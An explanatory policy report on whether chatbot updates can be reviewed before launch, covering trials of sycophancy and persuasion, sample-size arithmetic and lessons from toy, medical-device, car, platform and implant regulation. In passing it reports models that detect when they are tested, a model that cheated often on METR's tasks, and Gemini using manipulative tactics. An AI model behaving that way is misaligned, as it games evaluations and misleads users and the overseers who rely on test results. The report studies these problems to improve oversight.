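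Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialized slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

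People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may chat more. The trial also included few heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who confide in ChatGPT for hours every night.

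Only one of these longer trials tested flattery directly. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people in the flattering group were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

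The group given the flattering chatbot spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as well and was no less intellectually humble. The researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so regulators should wait for a replication before relying on that result. The researchers argue that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is possible if the effects last, but three weeks is too short to tell.

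### A trial that found a benefit

Some chatbots seem to help people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. In fall 2024, they gave it to some of 486 students at three American colleges for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. By the end, the students with the app reported moods 0.33 standard deviations more positive than those on the waiting list, and their loneliness had fallen more. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

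The students on the waiting list got nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting the app to work. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of companion apps that manipulate users who say goodbye, advises the company and owns shares in it. Still, the result is plausible, because the app sends people back to their friends. A reviewer who looked only for harm could not tell such an app from one that does nothing, and might demand changes that remove the benefit.

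### Persuasion and manipulation

UK AISI has also run large trials of persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Gausen puts the effect of the leading models at 12 to 16 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

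For a reviewer, the most useful finding is that further training and prompting affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size or personalization did. Hackenburg and colleagues raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% through further training and 27% through prompting. A company could therefore make an existing chatbot much more persuasive in an ordinary update. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

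Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a political question, one of two investments or one of two food supplements. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only a hidden goal and a rule against deception. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of using the chatbot.

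In the political conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally often, and more often than the cards did. The instructions had some effect on other topics. With investments, for example, the version with instructions strengthened people's existing preferences more often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because people noticed them.

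Results also differed between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A trial with Americans may therefore provide little evidence about the same chatbot's effect elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically expose participants to real harm, so the investments and supplements were invented and people risked only a small bonus payment. The researchers also did not study companionship or mental health, where many of the worst reported cases began. Google DeepMind published early results of this work in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, its summary of the model and its tests. A company can evidently run such trials for a particular model, at least when a conversation takes minutes rather than weeks.

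### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants, like the number of test conversations, depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection, the number of people needed in each of two groups whose average scores differ by *d* standard deviations is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ *d*²

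For a difference of 0.1, this gives 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Difference in standard deviations | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 |

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 16% of participants with a chatbot did not complete all the sessions. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 3,700 people to finish with two groups of 1,570. Paying each recruit for three hours at $12 an hour, the median rate in that trial, would cost about $134,000. That is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, so the weeks of waiting are probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

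Researchers need fewer people if they measure everyone before and after. If the two scores correlate at *r*, the required number falls from *n* to *n* × (1 − *r*²). With a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.1. Kirk and colleagues also adjusted for scores from the start of the trial, which helps explain why their estimate for emotional health was so precise.

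The formula also helps interpret a result of "no effect". Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people per group, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.2 but not 0.1. Their flattering chatbot may therefore have slightly reduced the time people spent with others without the trial detecting it.

Even a precise average can hide serious harm to a few people. If one user in 20 gets worse by two standard deviations and nobody else changes, the average falls by only 0.1 standard deviations. A trial should also report how many people got much worse, as Kirk and colleagues did when they counted those who wanted the chatbot more but liked it less.

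### Why rare harms escape

Suppose a new version of a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in one of every 100,000 users within a month. In a group of 1,570 people, the chance of seeing even one such case is about 1.6%. If nobody has an episode, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 520. Even with 77,000 people, as many as in the whole persuasion study, they would have only a 54% chance of seeing a case.

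A single case would prove little, because some people have psychotic episodes without using a chatbot. If one person in 100,000 would have an episode with the old version and two would with the new one, researchers would need about 2.35 million people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet one extra episode per 100,000 people could mean 8,000 more among the 800 million who were using ChatGPT each week in October 2025.

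Researchers can't ethically assign someone prone to delusions to a chatbot that they expect to feed those delusions, even though recruiting people at high risk could show them more cases. They usually keep the risk low instead. Cheng and colleagues chose everyday conflicts to avoid distressing participants. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone a button to report harm and end the session, and participants used it only for technical problems. That is a good sign for the trial's safeguards, but it also means that the trial had no reported crisis to study.

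A trial before launch would be somewhat easier to justify if it compared the new version with the one already released, since participants might end up using either anyway. It could perhaps include people with a history of mental illness if clinicians monitored them. The clinicians would have to step in at the first signs of danger, so the trial would count warning signs rather than hospitalizations.

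The trials were also short. The longest described here lasted six weeks, while some of the people whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed had talked with ChatGPT for months. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they still don't know what happened to the people who dropped out.

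### What a trial can reveal before launch

A company could learn within days whether an update makes people more certain that they are right, because such a trial takes each participant only about 20 minutes. Measuring growing attachment to a chatbot or dissatisfaction with friends takes three or four weeks, plus time for recruitment and analysis. Kirk and colleagues collected their data between April and June 2025 and published in December. A month-long trial would have taken much longer than the time OpenAI's April 2025 update was in use.

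Rare crises and effects that build up over a year will show up only after launch. The best way to detect them is to give the new version to a random part of the public first and compare those people with users who still have the old one. ChatGPT has enough users for this, since 2.35 million people were only about 0.3% of its weekly users in October 2025. But in the example above, about 47 people with the new version would have had a psychotic episode by the end of the month, compared with about 24 in the other group. The company would also have to infer these episodes from users' conversations, because it would not see their hospital records.

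Trials are too slow to run for every update, so reviewers would need an automated score that can stand in for them. The evidence so far is discouraging. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, automated scores for relationship-seeking rose as the researchers turned up that trait, and sycophancy rose too. But people became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking version, and the most extreme one put them off. A reviewer who relied on the automated scores would have picked the wrong version as the riskiest. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default behavior to the setting that produced the most attachment.

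Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the number of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds. Gemini used more of these tactics with simulated users than with real ones, so a simulation could exaggerate the problem.

Automated scores are still useful for enforcing rules about conduct. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to get around their judgment. On that view, a reviewer who catches a chatbot pressuring users to stay doesn't need a trial to show that they stayed. But a reviewer who claims that an update will make people more dependent does need evidence from people. Kirk and colleagues have come closest to checking automated scores against human attachment, using five versions of a model much smaller than the leading chatbots. Until someone repeats this with current models, a better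 score for emotional reliance means that the chatbot's answers have improved, but not necessarily that its users are less attached to it.

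## How other consumer products are reviewed before sale

A laboratory can check a toy for lead by measuring how much the paint contains and comparing the result with a legal limit. It doesn't need to observe children because medical researchers have already spent decades establishing what lead does to them. Nobody has established in the same way how a chatbot's sycophancy score relates to harm to its users. But regulators of other products have faced some of the problems that chatbots raise, including software that changes after approval, companies that cheat on tests and features that may be addictive.

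### Children's products

In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. A company that makes or imports a children's product must now send samples to an independent laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has approved. If the samples pass, the company issues a certificate and can sell the product.

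The company pays the laboratory, so the laboratory might be tempted to treat a good customer leniently. To prevent this, the testing rule (GPO, 2012) requires manufacturers to have a procedure for telling the CPSC immediately about any attempt to hide or unduly influence test results. Employees can report such attempts confidentially.

CPSC's *Periodic Testing* explains that a product in continuing production needs a new test at least every year, or every two or three years if the company does enough checking of its own. The product also needs a new test after any material change, meaning one that could affect whether it complies with the safety rules, such as a new supplier for a part. Eurofins' *Mastering US CPSIA Certification for Children's Products* (2025), a guide from a company that sells these tests, gives the example of a new zipper in a child's hoodie. Sometimes only the new part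 needs testing.

If one sample fails, the company must find and fix the cause before it can certify the product, even if the other samples passed, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Eurofins puts the maximum fine at $120,000 per violation and a little over $17 million for a related series.

Toy recalls announced by the CPSC fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 31 in 2013, and recalls because of lead fell from 19 to none. The agency also inspected more shipments at ports in those years, so laboratory tests don't account for the whole decline. Injuries did not fall. The CPSC estimates that US emergency rooms treated about 235,000 toy-related injuries in 2008 and 265,000 in 2012. Many were falls from scooters, which lead tests can't prevent, and lead poisoning rarely brings a child to an emergency room. The law seems to have reduced the faults that laboratories test for, without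 making toys much safer in other ways.

Outside testing is hardest on small companies, because a laboratory charges a workshop that sells 200 wooden trains about as much as a factory that sells 200,000. In 2011, Congress let very small manufacturers skip outside tests for some rules, but not for the worst hazards, such as lead paint and small parts that a child could choke on. The CPSC later reviewed its testing rules because they still have a significant impact on many small businesses, according to Consumer Protection Connection. It left them unchanged, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Third Party Testing and Certification of Children's Products Continued Without Change*. California's chatbot law, by contrast, exempts companies below its revenue threshold from audits until 2032, however risky their product is. The toy rules look like the better model, because a small company's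 companion app can be at least as harmful as a large company's.

Testing a sample reveals less about a chatbot than about a toy, because a chatbot gives every user different answers. A laboratory can learn a lot about a production run from one toy, although the CPSC warns that a single unit might be enough for 1,000 toys but not for a million. The toy rules also define a material change by reference to a safety standard. Without a standard for sycophancy, a company can't tell whether a warmer personality is a material change, like a new zipper, or an immaterial one, like a new label on the box.

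### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but the manufacturer does the testing and submits the results. The manufacturer also pays a fee, which in fiscal year 2026 was about $26,000 for an ordinary clearance and $579,000 for the full approval that the riskiest devices need. For a clearance, the manufacturer usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often doesn't require a clinical trial. If the FDA refuses either application, the manufacturer can't legally sell the device.

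Some evidence suggests that stricter review prevents harm. Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared 309 high-profile devices in a 2016 article in the *BMJ*. At the time, private certifiers approved devices in Europe, generally on less clinical evidence than the FDA required. Of the devices that came out first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that came out first in the United States. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences between the two groups. Stricter review usually delays access, however, and European patients did get many useful devices sooner.

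Software makes this kind of review harder because manufacturers want to keep improving it. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials described its three parts:

1. **The changes.** The manufacturer lists each planned modification and how the modified device should perform.
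2. **The method.** It sets out how it will develop and test each change, and what result counts as a pass.
3. **The impact.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The FDA reviews a device's change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later make a change listed in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's method and the change passes. If the change fails or isn't listed, the manufacturer must decide whether it needs a new application, and it usually does. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this approach to AI devices in general.

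One example is Fibresolve, AI software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease in people who have it and ruling it out in people who don't. The developers tested it only on data from patients who weren't in the training set. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

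Change plans are optional and still fairly rare. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. Of those 28, 15 were in radiology, where doctors can often check later whether the software was right. The plans save paperwork, but nobody seems to have compared how often devices with and without them cause harm, so their safety hasn't yet been shown.

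### AI therapists at the FDA

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should evaluate generative AI for mental health. The agency had by then authorized more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product that the committee discussed, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

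The committee saw benefits, especially for patients in rural areas. But it wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period, and it doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison group. Cachia and colleagues used a waiting list to test the wellness app Flourish, so their evidence might not have satisfied the committee. Members also wanted companies to track symptoms and use after launch, and to warn patients about overuse. They were more cautious about a version available without a prescription, partly because users might form unhealthy relationships with it.

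Some outside speakers thought the FDA's usual methods would not work. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research center, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an agency with so few resources. Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to provide an interface for independent researchers to test the products continuously. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that a company could use FDA authorization to protect itself if patients were harmed. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules were enough for low-risk products.

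Nine months later, in August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency presented it as a way to keep up with rapid innovation and stressed that it changes no policy (FDA, 2026). Its main idea, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), is to assess devices somewhat as doctors are assessed. A device would take standardized tests, show what it can do with real patient data or under a clinician's supervision, and then be reexamined regularly. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

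The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the telehealth group ATA Action wants the FDA to use change plans and to hold manufacturers accountable.

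The FDA has begun a pilot called TEMPO, in which selected companies can offer devices before they are authorized and collect data on how patients do. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists depression and anxiety among the eligible conditions. A clinician has to supervise the treatment, the device can't pose a potentially serious risk, and the company is expected to apply for authorization later. FDA (2026) announced the first participant on July 22. One of the companies, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, from Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, suggests that Limbic's device may be the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the US with the FDA's explicit knowledge. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of autumn 2026, the agency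 had not authorized any generative AI device.

None of this covers ChatGPT, because the FDA's authority depends largely on what a manufacturer intends its product to do, and OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression. A chatbot that doctors prescribe to a few thousand supervised patients may therefore need a clinical trial, while one that millions of people use for the same purpose on their own needs no FDA review. In a comment published by Stanford HAI, researchers proposed narrowing this gap by requiring companies to designate a separate version of their chatbot for therapy. That would help people who choose the therapy version, but many would probably keep confiding in the ordinary one.

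### Cars

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect, the company must recall it and repair it for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. This is close to what opponents of wider chatbot review propose, except that carmakers have to meet detailed federal standards and AI companies don't.

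In the European Union, a national authority has to approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority, or a technical service it has appointed, tests a sample car or watches the manufacturer test it, and the manufacturer pays. If the manufacturer later changes something the approval covers, it has to tell the authority, which can ask for new tests. The authority can also withdraw the approval.

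It is hard to tell which system works better. Americans are more than twice as likely as Europeans to die on the road, but they also drive more. In 2015, researchers at the University of Michigan and in Sweden compared how well cars protected people in similar crashes. European cars did better in front and side crashes, and American cars did better in rollovers. These differences have more to do with what the standards require than with who checks the cars.

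Volkswagen's diesel scandal is more instructive for chatbots. Exhaust rules are an exception to self-certification in the US, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a model before it goes on sale. Volkswagen got past regulators in the US and Europe by programming about 11 million cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and published their results in spring 2014. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after the EPA and California made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models.

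Like some cars, some AI models can detect when they are being tested, though their developers may not have intended it. The remedy for both is to compare test results with behavior in ordinary use. The European Union has applied this lesson to cars. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to check cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

Carmakers have redesigned their cars to get better crash ratings, even though the testers have no power to stop sales. The best-studied ratings come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It usually buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results. In its research, drivers of cars rated "good" in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". In Britain, the Rover 100 went out of production within a year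 of a terrible crash-test result in 1997.

But companies also learn to pass the specific test. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side front corner hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side too. A chatbot company could similarly train its model on a published set of sycophancy scenarios, so a tester would have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them often.

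Customers would also find ratings less useful for chatbots than for cars. People compare cars before spending thousands of dollars on one, and the car they buy has the same frame as the one tested. A chatbot's personality may have changed by the time customers read its rating.

### Online platforms and TikTok Lite

The EU's Digital Services Act covers harms closer to those of chatbots. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the risks their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year at the company's expense. The company then has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why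 it won't. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and order urgent interim measures.

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users of the app earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission worried that the rewards would be addictive, particularly for children. On April 17 it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment it should have done before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22 the Commission opened a formal investigation and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently and not to introduce a similar scheme.

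The case took 105 days, which is fast for a regulator. The Commission only had to ask for a document, not prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted. For the same reason, we can't tell from the case whether the rewards would have done much harm. The Commission has been much slower when it has had to judge the design itself. Its investigation into other parts of TikTok's design, such as endless scrolling, began in February 2024 and took two years to produce preliminary findings.

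The yearly audits played no role in the TikTok Lite case. An auditor arriving months after launch could have reported that the risk assessment was missing, but children would already have been collecting points for most of a year. California's law on chatbots used by children has the same problem because most of its audits also come after launch.

A reward scheme is also easier to notice than a change in a chatbot's personality. Anyone who opened TikTok Lite could see the points, and the Commission learned about them within days. If a company makes its chatbot slightly more flattering, a regulator may not know to ask about it. It is also unclear whether the act covers chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for search engines, but people also use ChatGPT without searching the web, for example when they ask it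 for comfort after a divorce.

### The PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. For years, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its application. British health officials later found that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as others.

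PIP's implants had the European safety mark. To get it, the company hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to examine its design files and quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. The certifier did not test implants or check the company's purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel. The rules at the time didn't clearly require it to do either.

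The fraud ended in March 2010, when French government inspectors visited the factory after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. The government then stopped sales and ordered a recall. The FDA had inspected PIP's factory ten years earlier because the company also wanted to sell saline implants in the US. It found serious manufacturing problems, and those implants were not approved. The FDA did not discover the silicone fraud, but its inspectors noticed problems at PIP before the certifier did.

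PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected one woman's claim. But in 2021, 11 years after the implants left the market, a Paris appeals court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Certifiers in Europe must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples.

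As with implants, an auditor who mainly checks procedures could miss differences between a company's files and its product. An AI company could show a careful process for measuring sycophancy while users talked with a version that had never gone through it. Chatbots are easier to inspect than implants in this respect, because a tester can open an ordinary account without telling the company and talk with the same product that customers use.

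### Which features made a difference

| Product | Who tests | When | Who pays | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products, US | Accepted laboratory | Before sale, after a material change, and at intervals | Company | No certificate |
| Medical devices, US | Company; FDA reviews | Before sale and after major changes outside an approved plan | Company | No authorization |
| Cars, US | Company; NHTSA spot-checks | Before sale; spot checks later | Company; government for spot checks | Recall |
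| Cars, EU | National authority or its technical service | Before sale and after relevant changes | Company | No approval |
| Crash ratings (IIHS) | Insurers' institute | Usually once a car is on sale | Insurers | Bad publicity |
| Large platforms, EU | Platform; auditors check | Yearly; own assessment before critical features | Platform | Fines or suspension |
| PIP implants, EU | Company; certifier checked files | Before sale and at announced visits | Company | Certifier could withdraw its certificate |

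Measurable standards helped most where the measurement tracked real harm, as with lead limits and crash tests. Companies could also design their products to the test, which is why some SUVs were stronger on one side. But the TikTok Lite case shows that a regulator can do without a numerical limit if the law requires a document whose absence is easy to prove. A law on chatbots could require companies to produce their assessment of any update within a day of a request. This would not guarantee a good assessment, but it would make it harder to launch an update first and write the assessment later.

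A rule that requires retesting after a material change works only if someone outside the company can tell that the change has happened. PIP's switch to industrial silicone should have led to a new review, but the company kept it secret. An honest company can overlook a change that matters, as OpenAI did when it expected its April 2025 update to be subtle. Periodic tests of the product on sale guard against both problems, and they don't require anyone to decide in advance which changes are material.

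The power to stop sales had the clearest effect. Volkswagen confessed when it faced losing approval for its next models, and TikTok backed down two days after the Commission threatened a suspension. Neither regulator had to use this power often for companies to take it seriously. Crash ratings are an important exception because they worked without it, but they relied on buyers who could compare similar cars and already wanted safer ones, while many chatbot users don't want a less flattering chatbot.

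The evidence on liability for certifiers is the weakest. The French judgment came too late to protect PIP's patients, and European rules on inspections had changed in the meantime, so nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the new rules. Liability should still make a certifier more careful, and it gives victims someone to sue if the manufacturer goes bankrupt, which matters more for small companion apps than for OpenAI or Google. But an auditor who could owe millions for a missed fault may refuse to examine those apps, or charge more than their makers can pay.

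## Whether review can keep pace with frequent updates

In 2026, the everyday version of ChatGPT got a new model or conversational style about every five weeks. Anyone proposing outside review before launch has to say which of these changes reviewers would examine and how long users would wait for each.

### How often chatbots change

Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The pace has since increased. OpenAI made eight changes to ChatGPT in eight and a half months of 2026, and the product had 1 billion weekly users by August. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company made the default chatbot more conversational on January 22 and more "measured and grounded" on February 10. On March 3 it released a new model with fewer caveats, and thirteen days later it changed that model to cut down on teasers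 such as "You'll never believe…". It released another default model on May 5 and revised its style on May 28. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* list further new default models on August 6 and October 7.

Google updates its Gemini app at least monthly. In January 2026, the app began drawing on a user's other Google apps to personalize its help, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in January's Gemini Drop* (2026). The February edition (2026) announced a new model.

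A company can also change a chatbot's answers without changing the model. OpenAI made the January 22 change by editing the system prompt. Twelve days earlier, it had shortened the time its reasoning model spends on an answer, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It accidentally shortened the time for the "Extended" setting too, and took 25 days to restore it. A company can't submit an accidental change like this for review before launch, because it doesn't know it has made one.

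Reviewers may also have to test several versions of a chatbot at once. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT sent conversations that showed acute distress to a different model from the one that handled ordinary chat, and on October 3 OpenAI changed which model received them. A reviewer who tested only the default model would have missed the responses a suicidal user received. Versions also differ while a new feature is being rolled out. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the May 5 model's stronger personalization went first to some paying users on the web.

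OpenAI now announces many of these changes, but its notes rarely include enough detail for an outsider to repeat a test. Gorijavolu and colleagues want a public log of changes to models, safety features and personalization that affect health answers. The log would cost little, and every form of review discussed below would need one.

### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the fullest public list of testing periods. Miclchen had an AI model gather the figures and then spot-checked them. The list includes only disclosed periods, which may not be typical.

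| Model | Tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had only days with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

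Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. Shorter windows can prevent a formal assessment. Apollo Research gave none for Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

These periods were all for reviewing major models for catastrophic risks. Nobody seems to have published how long an outsider would need to review a change of tone. A tester with ready-made scenarios might finish in a day. If the tester instead spent 20 business days on each ChatGPT update, they would be busy four weeks out of every five.

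More time doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task can take people before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to 50%. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. Chatbot reviewers would sometimes also lack a reliable result as a launch date approached.

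### What review would cost

No outside tester appears to have published the price of an evaluation. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. That arrangement works for a few major models a year, but it probably wouldn't cover every update of every companion app.

The cost of trials with people is easier to estimate. At the $134,000 estimated earlier for paying participants in one trial, 12 trials a year would cost about $1.6 million, excluding researchers' pay. That would be a small expense for OpenAI, but it could exceed the yearly revenue of a small companion app. California's law reduces the burden somewhat by letting a company write one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, or reuse an assessment it did under another law with a similar scope.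 Small companies could also share a set of automatic tests. They couldn't rely on OpenAI's results for the underlying model alone, because their own system prompts may change how it behaves, for example by making it act like a jealous girlfriend.

Delay is the more serious problem for a large company's users. A 30-day review of the October 3, 2025, update, which made ChatGPT much less likely to encourage emotional reliance, would have left people with the worse version until November. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, after the August 2026 update, answers to financial, medical and legal questions with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with the previous default model. OpenAI had also trained the new version to offer "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", so delaying it for a review meant to reduce flattery could have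 left users with a more flattering version for longer.

Supporters of review can reply that the April 2025 update looked like an improvement too. Before launch, the only evidence that an update is better comes from the company, and review is meant to check that evidence. A short delay may also do less harm than it seems, because companies already release many updates gradually. When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, schools and large businesses had seven days to try it before it became their default, and paying users could keep the old model for three months, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025). Waiting another week would have harmed few of them. This argument for delay is weaker when the update is a fix that protects people in crisis.

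Review also takes up company staff's time and risks leaks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tester with access to the probabilities a model assigns to words could work out details of its design. Testers who serve several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can limit them with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and on-site reading rooms.

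These precautions can also give the developer control over what the tester publishes. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as it did the earlier report on GPT-5. METR understood that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on nonpublic information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Leaks should be a smaller problem in a review of sycophancy, because the tester mostly talks with the chatbot. The main secrets would be the launch date and how the new version sounds.

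Requiring a review of every update would also give companies a reason to save up changes and release them together. OpenAI already does this to some extent, as it did with the April 2025 update. Larger bundles would make it harder to find the cause of a fault, but there would be fewer launches, and each might get more attention.

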